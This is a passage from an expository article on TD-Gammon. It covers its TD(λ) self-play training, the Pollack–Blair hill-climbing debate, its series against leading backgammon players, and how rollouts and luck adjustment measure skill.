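- λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much a new error affects the estimates for earlier positions.

In the experiments with the raw board, Tesauro settled on α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 after some trial and error.

Take one output and a single weight, the one that connects a certain hidden unit to it. The gradient for such a weight is Y(1 − Y) times the hidden unit's value. Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance in each of the first three positions of a game, while the hidden unit has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The three gradients are then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. No weight has changed yet, because the estimate has stayed the same. Now White rolls well, and the estimate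 for the fourth position is 0.60. The weight changes by

0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × (0.7² × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20) = 0.01 × 0.2945 ≈ 0.003.

The third position accounts for about two thirds of the change because it is the most recent and the hidden unit was most active there. If the same position came up again, the change to this weight alone would raise the estimate by only about 0.0006. But the rule adjusts every weight in the network on every turn, for many thousands of games. Good rolls push the estimates up and bad ones push them down, but these effects should largely cancel over many games.

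When the game ends, the actual result z replaces the next estimate. If the last estimate was 0.90, the error is +0.10 if White wins (z = 1) and −0.90 if White loses (z = 0). Only this final step brings in outside information. The earlier steps compare one of the network's guesses with another, so the network learns very little from them at first. Once it has learned sensible values for positions near the end of the game, those values serve as targets for the positions before them.

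With λ = 0, each error corrects only the latest estimate. With λ = 1, it corrects the latest estimate and all earlier ones equally. The differences after position k add up to z − Y[k], so this has roughly the same effect as training every position on the final result. A value of 0.7 has an effect between these two.

Tesauro had no guarantee that this would work. The existing proofs that TD(λ) settles on a solution covered only simpler cases, such as a network without hidden units that predicts the results of fixed play. Here, every change to the weights could change the play, and with it the chances that the network was being trained to predict. The program could have ended up with a poor strategy and predictions that were correct as long as both sides played it.

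### What self-play achieved

The networks nevertheless improved from the beginning. In the first few thousand games they learned to hit blots, avoid leaving their own exposed, close points and take checkers off. A plain weighted sum of the inputs can express context-free rules like these, such as "blots are bad". Tesauro judged that a network with only these rules played better than a typical human beginner. After tens of thousands of games, the networks learned rules that depend on the rest of the board. For example, the 7-point, just outside the home board, is worth holding while a player still has checkers to bring round, but checkers left there become a burden once the others are home. Berliner had needed application coefficients to write such rules by hand.

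Tesauro could interpret the weights of two hidden units in the best network. One unit responded to the lead in the race, and the other to the chances of an attack. The second had large weights for closed points in Black's home board and for White checkers waiting to re-enter. Nobody had programmed either feature, and game programmers had been trying to make a program discover its own features since Samuel's work on checkers.

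Tesauro compared these self-taught networks with others that had the same inputs but learned from an expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions. He tested both kinds over 10,000 games, so the figures are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Contest | Result for the best self-taught network |
|---|---|
| Against Gammontool | 66.2% (best expert-trained network: 59.4%) |
| Against the best expert-trained network | 55% |
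| Against Neurogammon | 50% |

The network that reached these scores had 40 hidden units and had played 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It matched the Olympiad champion without any features or expert examples.

Tesauro noticed a difference in style that may explain part of the self-taught networks' advantage over the expert-trained ones. The expert-trained networks had learned to build blockades, as good human players do, but these often led to complicated positions with both sides trapped, which the networks could not evaluate accurately. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack instead. A network that learns from its own games at least gets practice in the positions its style produces, whereas one that imitates experts can end up in positions it cannot evaluate accurately.

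The network played the early stages of the game well and the late stages worse. This was unexpected, because positions near the end are soon followed by the result and so should be the easiest to learn. Tesauro concluded that the form of the network and its inputs mattered more than the distance to the final result.

Justin Boyan independently confirmed the main result in his 1992 master's thesis, *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*. He then split the evaluation among several networks, each for a different kind of position, which improved play significantly. His best program finished second at the 1992 Olympiad.

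### From the raw board to version 2.1

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs. The best of the new networks had 80 hidden units and more than 25,000 weights, and trained for over 300,000 games, which took more than a month of computing. It won 73 percent of games against Gammontool and nearly 60 percent against Neurogammon. That put it just below the experts on Tesauro's rough human scale, a level he called "near-expert" in *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Tesauro, 1992). Networks of this kind became version 1.0 of TD-Gammon.

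Only the earlier TD-Gammon experiments produced a program that taught itself from nothing, though TD-Gammon in general is sometimes described that way. From version 1.0 on, a person chose the network's input features, and the network learned from self-play how much they mattered.

Version 2.0 had much more training and looked one turn further ahead, to the opponent's next roll and reply. In his first paper on self-play, Tesauro had expected only a small or moderate gain from the extra look-ahead and hoped for larger gains from bigger networks and better features. He suggested that all three together might produce a world-class player.

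| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Training games | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self-play experiments (best) | Raw board | 40 | 200,000 | 1-ply |
| Basis of version 1.0 | Board and features | 80 | Over 300,000 | 1-ply |
| Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Board and features | 80 in a later version | About 1,500,000 in a later version | 2-ply |

The first two rows come from Tesauro's papers. His 1995 article confirms the 2-ply search but gives no network sizes or numbers of games for versions 2.0 and 2.1. The figures in the last row are less certain than the others because they come from an encyclopedia article, *TD Gammon*, which reports that the program stopped improving after about 1,500,000 games.

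### Good choices from poor estimates

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best play may be only a few hundredths better than the next. These errors did not necessarily prevent expert play, because the program could rank the best play first without estimating its equity exactly.

All the candidate plays start from the same position and change only a few checkers, so the network receives similar inputs for each, and its estimates tend to be off by about the same amount. Suppose one play is worth +0.10 and another +0.07. If the network overestimates the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.11, it values them at +0.20 and +0.18 and still chooses the better play.

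Suppose, for illustration, that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors for the two plays were independent, the network would choose the worse play about 42 percent of the time, little better than chance. If they had a correlation of 0.99, it would choose the worse play only about 2 percent of the time.

The errors cancel less well when the candidate plays lead to very different positions, such as when one play starts a race and another keeps contact. They do not cancel at all in doubling decisions, which depend on the actual value. If the program has a 22 percent chance of winning but the network estimates 27 percent, it will accept a double that it should decline. A program can therefore play its checkers at master level and still be weaker at handling the doubling cube.

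### Why dice may help

Other researchers had tried self-play in checkers and Go, sometimes with very poor results. In a game without dice, a program that always makes the move it rates highest will keep repeating much the same game, and can settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Tesauro suggested several reasons why backgammon was different.

First, the dice vary the positions the program reaches. Even when it always makes the play it rates highest, the rolls lead it into positions it would never have chosen, and it learns something new from some of them. The dice also help bring every game to an end. Checkers move backwards only when they are hit, so even two random players eventually finish, and the network gets a result to learn from. In a game without dice, two untrained players could repeat the same moves forever.

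Dice also make position values easier to learn. In chess, perfect play from a position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can change the result. In backgammon, the true value is an average over future rolls, and it usually changes only a little when one checker moves. A network fits gradual changes more easily than sudden ones. The simple, context-free rules that networks learn first also produce decent play in backgammon. Tesauro doubted that they would in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

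Dice also have a disadvantage, which Tesauro had pointed out in his first paper on self-play. TD(λ) uses the next estimate as a target for the current one, and after an extreme roll the next estimate may be a poor measure of how good the position was beforehand. Learning from such targets should be slow. Tesauro offered his account as a set of insights and wrote that a complete understanding was still far off. He had not tested backgammon without dice or removed the supposed advantages one at a time.

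### Pollack and Blair's hill-climber

TD(λ) may explain less of TD-Gammon's success if backgammon itself makes self-play easy. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tested this in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* They kept a network and raw inputs much like Tesauro's but replaced TD(λ) with hill-climbing, which is little more than trial and error.

Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. In each generation, the program copied the current champion, added small random changes to the copy's weights and had the two play a few games. At first the copy replaced the champion if it won more than half of them. The networks improved quickly and then stalled, because a few games of backgammon cannot show which of two similar players is better, and a lucky challenger often replaced a stronger champion.

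Pollack and Blair made two changes. The networks now played pairs of games with the same dice, switching sides between games, so that neither gained much from lucky rolls. Instead of replacing the champion, a successful challenger now moved the champion's weights only 5 percent of the way towards its own. To succeed, a challenger at first had to win three games out of four, later five out of six and finally seven out of eight.

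Pollack and Blair used Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices, as a benchmark. Their champion network won no games against it at the start, about 33 percent after 20,000 generations and 40 percent after 100,000. Their best networks reached about 45 percent. Because their method used no gradients and no estimates of the chance of winning, they concluded that TD learning had been "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. They credited backgammon itself and a training set-up in which the opponent improves along with the learner.

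Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, expanded the experiments and softened the claim. They now wrote that TD-Gammon's success was "not principally due" to TD learning, but agreed that TD learning had provided some advantage and denied that hill-climbing was as good in general. They also reported that the first result was fragile, since only one of ten further runs on the original timetable produced a competitive player. When they raised the standard for challengers only after more than 15 percent of challenges were succeeding, all ten runs produced competitive players, though none was quite as good as the first.

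To test the effect of an improving opponent, they trained some networks against a fixed opponent taken from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the first run. Networks facing the weakest opponent learned fast at first, then slowed as they began to win easily. Those facing the strongest learned very slowly until they could win a fair share of games. Self-play with the same scoring method did better than all three, which is direct evidence for the half of their explanation that concerns the improving opponent. Self-play presumably did better because it always provides an opponent of about the right strength.

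Pollack and Blair's evidence that the nature of backgammon helped the network learn is more indirect. They had the champion from generation 100,000 play itself, then estimated each side's chance of winning at sampled positions by playing each one out 200 times. While the two sides were still in contact, that chance usually stayed between 15 and 85 percent. An early mistake therefore rarely decided the game, and later moves still affected the result, so the network could learn from them. Pollack and Blair contrasted this with Monopoly, which also has dice but where an early lead tends to grow. They acknowledged that stronger players might reverse their fortunes less often, and they did not train the hill-climber on another game for comparison.

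### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair's argument depended on their networks being about as good as Tesauro's early ones. They could not check this, because they had neither Gammontool nor Neurogammon, and Tesauro had never tested those networks against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, now did so, with 10,000 games for each figure:

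| Hidden units | Against Gammontool | Against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| 40 | 65.5% | 60.2% |

The Gammontool figures slightly overstated the networks' strength, because Gammontool took over for both sides once a game became a pure race, where the networks were weak. In the Pubeval column, each network played its own races, as Pollack and Blair's had. Tesauro's 20-unit network is the fair comparison because its design was almost the same as theirs. It won 55.7 percent of games against Pubeval, while theirs won 40 to 45 percent. This may understate the gap, because Tesauro's network sometimes took risks to win a gammon, and the test counted gammons only as ordinary wins.

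Tesauro converted the difference into about 400 to 550 points on the rating system used in human tournaments, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. The conversion is imprecise, but the difference is much too large to come from luck, and it disproves the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels.

Tesauro suspected that the hill-climber had learned only the context-free rules. Pubeval scores positions with weighted sums of the raw inputs, one for races and one for everything else. A network with hidden units can in principle do better, and Tesauro's did, but the hill-climber could not match Pubeval. When he repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, his best result against Pubeval was 41 percent, and the weights were still very small when progress stopped. With such small weights, the squashing function in each hidden unit is almost linear, so the whole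 network behaves like one weighted sum. He did not know why the weights stayed small. Perhaps the training was too short, or random changes to thousands of weights at once were too crude.

The hill-climber's results still support a narrower version of Pollack and Blair's claim, that self-play in backgammon can take a network from no knowledge to some real skill with hardly any learning method. Tesauro found this surprising. But the hill-climber lost to Pubeval more often than it won, so its results cannot explain how TD-Gammon became stronger than Neurogammon. These experiments suggest that the game and self-play made early progress easy, while TD(λ) was responsible for much of the later progress. Tesauro's hand-made features and deeper search, which the hill-climber lacked, further improved later versions of TD-Gammon.

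*GP-Gammon* (2005) describes backgammon players produced by another form of trial-and-error evolution, genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of the weights of a fixed network. The best player won 58 percent of 1,000 games against Pubeval, slightly less than Tesauro's 40-unit network had scored without any features.

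## TD-Gammon's games against leading players

Tesauro could run thousands of games between TD-Gammon and another program, but the resulting percentages were hard to relate to human skill. Games against people allow a direct comparison, but as Tesauro noted in 1995, they are so slow that a series usually ends after a few dozen. TD-Gammon played at least four series against leading players between 1991 and 1998. It lost these four by a total of 29 points in 229 games.

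| Version | Year | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | Goulding, Woolsey, Snellings, Sylvester, Russell and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1993 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.1 | 1998 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

### From 1991 to the session with Robertie

TD-Gammon 1.0 played 51 games against Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis, a Dallas player then rated 11th in the world, and lost an average of 0.25 points per game. Robertie later estimated in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* that it would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players in the long run. Tesauro called the two figures consistent, but Robertie had been one of the opponents and may have had the score in mind when he made his estimate.

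Version 2.0 first appeared in public at the 1992 World Cup, a major tournament separate from the world championship in Monte Carlo. It played 38 exhibition games there against at least five people, including Joe Sylvester, a former World Cup winner; Kit Woolsey, who was fifth in the ratings that year; and Joe Russell, whom *All Backgammon World Champions* lists as the 1989 winner. Each opponent played fewer than eight games on average, so the result compares the program with leading players as a group and gives very little evidence about any one of them.

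Robertie played all 40 games against version 2.1. He trailed until the last game and won the session by a single point. He now judged that the program played at a strong master level, within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) gives much the same estimate in its abstract.

The only real faults Robertie found were small errors in endgame technique and in using the doubling cube. He also thought the program would be the favourite against anyone in a long money session or a gruelling tournament such as the World Cup, because it never gets tired or careless. This is a stronger claim than near-equality with the best players, and it depends on how much the human opponent's play would decline over a long event.

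Version 3.0 followed in 1995. According to *TD Gammon*, it won a 25-point match against the American expert Neil Kazaross. Even a match of that length is weak evidence of which player is better, because a clearly weaker player could win about one in five.

### The 1998 exhibition

In July 1998, TD-Gammon played Davis again at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Madison, Wisconsin. AAAI's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1998) listed backgammon, chess and Scrabble among the games in which it was not clear whether people or computers were better. The organisers planned to spread the backgammon over several days to allow enough games to give more insight into the question. Davis and Tesauro were to comment on the games for the audience, and the organisers described the event as an educational exhibition, not a competition.

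Tesauro had trained version 3.1 for the occasion on more than six million games. It lost by eight points over 100 games, according to *TD Gammon*, which attributes the defeat mainly to one game in which the program made a bad double and lost a gammon, giving up 32 points. A gammon counts double, so the cube must have been at 16, far above its usual level.

TD-Gammon was therefore 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. That does not make it the real winner, because leaving out a player's worst game always improves the result, and doubling is part of backgammon. A program that doubles in the wrong positions will sometimes lose a lot of points in one game, and Robertie had already criticised TD-Gammon's handling of the cube. But the size of the loss also depended on the rolls after the double, and with different dice the same mistake might have lost no points or even won some.

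### Was Davis the world champion?

*TD Gammon* describes the 1998 series as a loss to the world champion, and other accounts repeat this. The claim may come from AAAI's conference page, which billed the program's opponent as "world champion Malcolm Davis". The page also carried a disclaimer that participants might or might not be the champions of their games.

Davis did not hold the Monte Carlo title, and *All Backgammon World Champions* does not list him among the champions from 1977 to 1998. Jerry Grandell of Sweden won it in 1997, as Bray reported at the time, and Michael Meyburg of Germany won it in 1998. The Independent reported that Meyburg was only the second person, after Robertie, to win it twice.

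He had, however, won the World Cup in 1996, and AAAI may have been thinking of that title. The Gammon Press' *Memories of Malcolm* (2020) describes the final, in which he beat Woolsey in a best-of-five series of 13-point matches. This was probably a better test of skill than the single 25-point match that decided the Monte Carlo title in 1979 and 1997. According to the US Backgammon Federation's page *American Backgammon Hall of Fame*, Davis was also one of only seven players who had been voted onto every "Giants of Backgammon" list, so the mistake about his title does not mean he was a weak opponent. The federation also credits him with beating TD-Gammon in 1997, but gives no score.

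### How much luck a series contains

To judge these results, we need to know how much the score of a single game varies. Most money games are worth one, two or four points, but a few are worth many more. In *statistics*, Müller (1999) asked a newsgroup how far luck could move the score over 50, 100 or 1,000 games. Gary Wong, of the University of Arizona's computer science department, replied that 9 was a reasonable figure for the variance of a money game. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is therefore 3 points.

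Wong had no theoretical reason for choosing 9. Several hundred of his own games had a variance of 8.4, and he had seen similar results from other people. In the same discussion, Stig Eide gave a rule that implies a slightly lower standard deviation, about 2.4 points. Both figures are for games with the doubling cube, which was clearly in use in the Davis series and presumably in the others.

Good and bad luck partly cancel over a series. The uncertainty in the average score, called the standard error, is

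standard error = standard deviation / √(number of games).

With a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√40 = 0.47 points per game over 40 games and 3/√100 = 0.30 over 100. If the program's true average were zero, its score would fall within two standard errors of zero about 95 percent of the time. The table shows the actual scores with the same margin.

| Version | Points per game | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
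|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.42 | −1.10 to +0.59 |
| 2.0 | −0.18 | 0.49 | −1.16 to +0.79 |
| 2.1 | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.97 to +0.92 |
| 3.1 | −0.08 | 0.30 | −0.68 to +0.52 |

All four ranges extend well below and well above zero. Even the Davis series, the most precise of the four, is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from a loss of half a point per game to a win of half a point. Robertie put BKG at −0.3 to −0.4, well inside that range. On the score alone, the version that Tesauro trained on six million games might have been no stronger than BKG. Eide's lower figure narrows the range to −0.56 to +0.40, which still includes Robertie's estimate for BKG.

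The Davis series was probably also more variable than Wong's figure suggests. With a variance of 9, the squared scores of 100 games should add up to about 900, but the 32-point game alone contributes 1,024. Even if every other game had been worth only one point, the standard deviation would have been 3.35. Wong had warned that the cube produces a few extreme scores, though he thought this would cause little trouble over 50 games or more.

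The closest result, version 2.1's one-point loss to Robertie over 40 games, may be the most misleading, because it is only weak evidence that the two were equally strong. The standard deviation of the total score over 40 games is 19 points. A program 0.2 points per game weaker than Robertie would lose by eight points on average, only seven points from the actual score. That score is only about 7 percent more likely if the two were equal than if the program was that much weaker.

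Very close scores are also unusual between equal players. In the discussion Müller started, David desJardins pointed out that, on Wong's figures, two equal players would finish 1,000 games within six points of each other only 5 percent of the time.

The rise in scores over the first three series, from −0.25 to −0.18 to −0.03, is only weak evidence that the program improved. The standard error of the difference between versions 1.0 and 2.1 is 0.63, nearly three times the difference itself, and three equally strong programs would produce scores in rising order about one time in six. Tesauro did have good reasons to expect version 2.1 to be better, since it had trained for longer and looked further ahead.

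All 229 games together give an average of −0.13 with a standard error of 0.20, for a range of −0.52 to +0.27. The games were played by four versions of different strength, but they show that TD-Gammon as a whole was better than the best earlier commercial program, which Robertie had put at −0.66. It is still unclear whether TD-Gammon was as good as its opponents, because a program equal to them would do this badly or worse about one time in four.

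### How many games it would take

For Zehr's wide gap in skill, an edge of 0.1 points per game, to equal two standard errors, the number of games n must satisfy

2 × 3/√n = 0.1, so √n = 60 and n = 3,600.

That is 36 times as long as the Madison exhibition. Using Eide's lower figure, it is about 2,300 games, still ten times as many as TD-Gammon played in all four series.

Even 3,600 games would often be inconclusive. If the true edge is 0.1, the measured edge will fall below 0.1, and therefore below two standard errors, half the time. The players would need about 7,300 games to have a four-in-five chance of a result above two standard errors.

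Halving the edge to be detected also quadruples the number of games needed. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players. Detecting an edge of 0.03 points per game would take 40,000 games, and no human could play to the same standard for that long. An edge of one point per game reaches two standard errors after 36 games, which is why short series could separate TD-Gammon from ordinary commercial programs but not from Robertie.

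### What an expert can see in the play

Robertie's opinion of version 2.1 is better evidence of its strength than his one-point win, provided that he could recognise its mistakes. BKG and Villa each had about 15 real choices per game. At that rate, version 2.1 would make about 600 decisions in a 40-game session, and an expert can judge each one regardless of how the dice fall afterwards.

Tesauro acknowledged that such judgements are partly subjective, and noted that experts had abandoned beliefs nearly all of them once shared. Robertie could have rated the program too highly if he misunderstood a position in the same way it did, or too low if he mistook a better play than he knew for an error. He did credit it with a few new strategies that improved on how top players usually played, so he did not mark it down simply for being different.

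Turning an impression of the play into points per game adds more uncertainty. An expert may notice that a program handles certain endings badly, but how many points it loses depends on how often those endings occur and how serious each error is. Tesauro did not report any calculation behind Robertie's figures. People could not realistically have played enough games to correct an estimate as fine as a few hundredths of a point.

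Robertie also had reasons to be impressed, since earlier programs had been far weaker and he had just come close to losing a long session to this one. His 1993 book about his games with TD-Gammon, *Learning from the Machine*, would have interested readers less if the program had been mediocre. This does not mean he exaggerated, but his was only one opinion, and he knew which side the program had played. A more careful test would have asked several experts to judge a mixture of human and computer games without telling them who had played which side or who had won.

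Robertie's prediction about long sessions needs a different kind of evidence. If the program was a few hundredths of a point behind the best human play, it would become the favourite once its opponent lost more than that through fatigue and carelessness. This is plausible, because a few careless decisions in a long session could be enough, but Robertie gave no measurement of how much tired experts lose. Steadiness also has a disadvantage, because a program that does not learn during a session will repeat its mistakes, and an observant opponent could steer the game towards the endgames and doubling decisions it handles badly.

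The Davis exhibition came closest to testing Robertie's prediction. Davis was then in his mid-sixties, judging by the age The Gammon Press gave at his death, and he played 100 games in a few days at a busy conference. He finished only eight points ahead, and the standard deviation over 100 games is about 30 points, so the result does not show whether Robertie was right.

Woolsey thought even more highly of TD-Gammon than Robertie did. He had gone through dozens of its games and checked the difficult decisions with computer rollouts, so he was not relying only on his own judgement.

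## Judging play move by move and taking out the luck

In a rollout, a program plays a position out many times and averages the scores. This lets an analyst test a single play without waiting for two players to finish thousands of games. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, specify that the same fixed method chooses moves for both sides. To compare two plays, the analyst rolls out the position after each and prefers the play with the higher average.

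### How far to trust a rollout

One listing from eXtreme Gammon (2011) compares ways of playing a 6-2 near the start of a game. Moving one checker from the 13-point to the 5-point had an equity of −0.2033. Moving two checkers, one from 24 to 18 and the other from 8 to 6, had an equity of −0.2592, with a margin of ±0.0068. The program rolled out 10,368 games, which is 8 × 36 × 36, so each combination of the first two rolls could come up exactly eight times.

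With Gary Wong's standard deviation of three points per game, the same number of ordinary games would leave a margin of about ±0.06, enough to hide the difference between the two plays. The actual margin is much smaller because the program used variance reduction, which subtracts an estimate of the luck from every game it plays out. A hundred games with variance reduction may be as accurate as 2,500 without it, according to a summary in Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Articles*.

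Playing more games does not make up for bad play by the program. But a rollout can still correct the program's own judgment, because each game ends in a real win or loss instead of an estimate. The program also makes mistakes for both sides, and after both of the plays being compared, so much of their effect cancels. Tesauro reported that experts had learned this from Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that did not play at expert level. They trusted its rollouts for choosing moves in most positions without too much contact, but less for doubling decisions. They trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts for nearly everything, though one decision usually took several hours to compute.

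A program's errors for the two sides don't cancel out when one side has the harder task. If the program handles back games badly, its rollouts will undervalue every play that leads to one. Running a million games makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias.

### From lost equity to an error rate

An error is the equity of the best play minus the equity of the play actually made. Backgammon Galore's *Game number 9* gives GNU Backgammon's analysis of a 2003 match in Monte Carlo between Jon Royset and Moshe Tissona. Royset had a 6-3 to play. He could have closed his 5-point, which players usually want very much, for an equity of +0.103, but he moved one checker from 24 to 18 and another from 13 to 10, for +0.218. This was the program's first choice, so his error was zero. Closing the 5-point would have been an error of 0.115. Chuck Bower, who annotated the match, explained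 that Tissona had the better home board and Royset's rear checkers were exposed, so securing them took priority.

Adding up a player's errors gives a total for the game or match. In money play, GNU Backgammon's *Checker play statistics* gives one total with each error multiplied by the cube's value and another without that multiplication. An error of 0.1 with the cube on 4 counts as 0.4 points in the first total and 0.1 in the second.

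The error rate divides the total by the number of decisions, but programs count decisions differently. GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* counts moves with more than one legal play, plus doubling decisions that were close or led to a double. Snowie 4 divided by all of both players' moves, including forced ones. Over about 300 matches, GNU Backgammon's rate averaged 1.4 times Snowie's, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which program calculated it.

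### A game the worse player wins

Luck can be measured in the same unit as errors. Zare (2000), in *A Measure of Luck*, defined the luck of a roll as the equity after it, assuming the best play, minus the equity before it. (Douglas Zare is a mathematician who wrote a column on backgammon theory.) The equity before a roll is the average over all 21 possible rolls, in which each mixed roll counts 2/36 and each double 1/36:

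luck = equity after this roll − average equity over the 21 rolls.

A short ending shows how luck and error add up. White has two checkers left, both on the 4-point, and has just rolled 2-1. Black has four checkers on the 1-point, so Black will finish next turn with a double and the turn after that with any other roll. Neither player can win a gammon, and there is no cube.

White cannot take a checker off with this roll. Moving one checker three steps leaves checkers on the 4- and 1-points, and 29 of the 36 rolls will then take both off next turn. Moving each checker once leaves them on the 3- and 2-points, and only 25 rolls will do it. White gets another turn only if Black fails to roll a double, which happens 30 times in 36. The equities of the two plays are therefore

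2 × (30/36) × (29/36) − 1 = +0.343 and 2 × (30/36) × (25/36) − 1 = +0.157.

White chooses the second play, Black rolls 6-3, and White rolls 5-3 and wins. With rounded figures, White's account looks like this:

| Event | Equity before | Equity after | Luck | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White plays 2-1 wrongly | +0.343 | +0.157 | | −0.185 |
| Black rolls no double | +0.157 | +0.389 | +0.231 | |
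| White rolls 5-3 | +0.389 | +1 | +0.611 | |
| Total | | | +0.843 | −0.185 |

Six of Black's 36 possible rolls are doubles, which leave White with −1. The other 30 leave White with +0.389, so White's weighted average before the roll is +0.157. Black rolled 6-3, which is not a double, so White gained the difference of 0.232.

White won after making the only error in the ending. Zare's *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill* states the general rule:

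final result − starting equity = net luck + net skill.

A player's net skill is the opponent's errors minus the player's own. Here the left side is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657, and the right side is 0.843 − 0.185 = 0.658, which differs only because of rounding. A whole game starts even, so a player's net skill is the result minus the luck.

Strong players are therefore lucky more often than weak ones. In a match to one point, a master beats a beginner about 75 percent of the time, according to freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016). If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the master's better play is worth 0.5 on average. The master then needs only about +0.5 of luck to win, while the beginner needs +1.5. On average, the master is slightly lucky in three matches out of four and very unlucky in the other.

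Zare used the same method to answer players who accused the free version of JellyFish of cheating with the dice. A program that cheated this way would be too lucky over a long run, however well it played. He reported that unbiased estimates of JellyFish's luck showed nothing unusual.

### Why a flawed program can still give a fair result

Comparing two players' error totals favours whoever plays most like the program doing the analysis. GNU Backgammon's manual describes an extreme case in which the program's 0-ply setting, which does not look ahead, analyses a game between itself and the stronger 2-ply setting. The error totals will make 0-ply the favourite, because the analysis counts none of 0-ply's moves as errors but does count some of 2-ply's best moves.

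For an unbiased measure, GNU Backgammon offers the luck-adjusted result:

luck-adjusted result = actual result − the player's net luck.

The manual describes this as adding the luck, which is correct only if one counts luck from the opponent's side. In its *Luck analysis*, GNU Backgammon normally estimates luck with 0-ply evaluations, the same shallow ones that make its error totals unreliable. In GammOnLine, David Montgomery quoted Rob Maier's objection to a similar use of them in rollouts: "aren't we doing the rollouts because we don't really trust their evaluations?"

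According to Zare, the program should evaluate the best play for each of the 21 possible rolls and compare the value for the actual roll with the average. The estimated luck then averages zero over fair dice, however poor the evaluations are. Subtracting it therefore cannot change a player's long-run score, so bad evaluations add noise without favouring either side.

We can test this on the ending above. Suppose a program overrates White's checkers on the 3- and 2-points, and gives White +0.7 instead of the true +0.389 once Black has failed to roll a double. Before Black's roll, the program averages six doubles at −1 and 30 other rolls at +0.7, and values White's play at +0.417. If it values the better play correctly, at +0.343, it prefers the wrong play and will mark the correct one as an error.

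Now let it estimate the luck. If Black rolls a double, the program records luck of −1.417 for White, and the adjusted result is −1 + 1.417 = +0.417. If Black does not, White gains +0.283 of luck, and White's last roll then decides the game. The program can see which rolls win, so it compares that roll with the correct average of +0.389. The adjusted result is +0.106 whether White wins or loses. Black rolls a double one time in six, so the long-run average is

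(1 × 0.417 + 5 × 0.106) / 6 = +0.157,

which is the true value of the play the program overrated. A perfect evaluator would have given +0.157 every time.

If the program had instead compared the last roll with its own earlier estimate of +0.7, every game would have come out at +0.417, its original mistake. Zare found this bias in the way Snowie measured luck.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single game. Zare adjusted a one-point match that JellyFish had won against Snowie. On the scale from −1 to +1, JellyFish's estimated luck was +0.865, which left a net skill of +0.135, or about a 57 percent chance of winning. An error count by Snowie at its strongest setting put Snowie slightly ahead instead. Zare thought the biased count was probably closer to the truth for this one match, because the luck adjustment was still very noisy. Averaging over more matches reduces that noise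 but not the bias in the error count.

Zare guessed that even this crude adjustment left only a fifth to a tenth of the original noise. A program that wins 60 percent of its matches should win 15 out of 25 on average, but luck will bring that down to 12 or fewer about 15 percent of the time, and up to 18 or more just as often. Under assumptions he called plausible, the adjusted score would fall between 14 and 16 wins 88 percent of the time. Reaching the same precision without the adjustment would take more than ten times as many matches.

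### Where TD-Gammon differed from the experts

In the written assessment that Tesauro published, Woolsey said he had no doubt that TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own. He thought it had a definite edge over humans in complex positions, where players must rely on judgement rather than calculation. He called its choices between bold and safe plays "nothing short of phenomenal".

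Woolsey still claimed an advantage in a few technical areas, such as building up a home board when the opponent offers no contact, and bringing checkers home past an anchor, a point the opponent still holds there. People can often work out the right play in such positions. Woolsey published no error totals with his assessment, so we can't tell from it how many points per game the program's judgement was worth. But he was ranked third in the world when Tesauro's article appeared, and had little to gain from saying that a program's judgement was better than his.

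Readers could soon make similar comparisons themselves using *Annotated Match*, in which Woolsey and Bagai published a match they had played in February 1994, with their own comments and TD-Gammon's top three choices for each play. Both men often changed their minds about a move when they looked at it again.

TD-Gammon had already changed how people opened the game. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the 1 in an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which means moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point. The checker is alone there, and 15 of the opponent's 36 rolls hit it, but if the opponent misses, the player can close a valuable point next turn. TD-Gammon preferred splitting, which moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point.

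Bill Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts of these openings in 1992, and they favoured the split. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared. The tournament results did not depend on any program's evaluations, but luck affected them as much as any others, and players who expect a new idea to work may also copy it quickly. The early rollouts did not settle the question, since the slot with 2-1 had come back into use by 2006.

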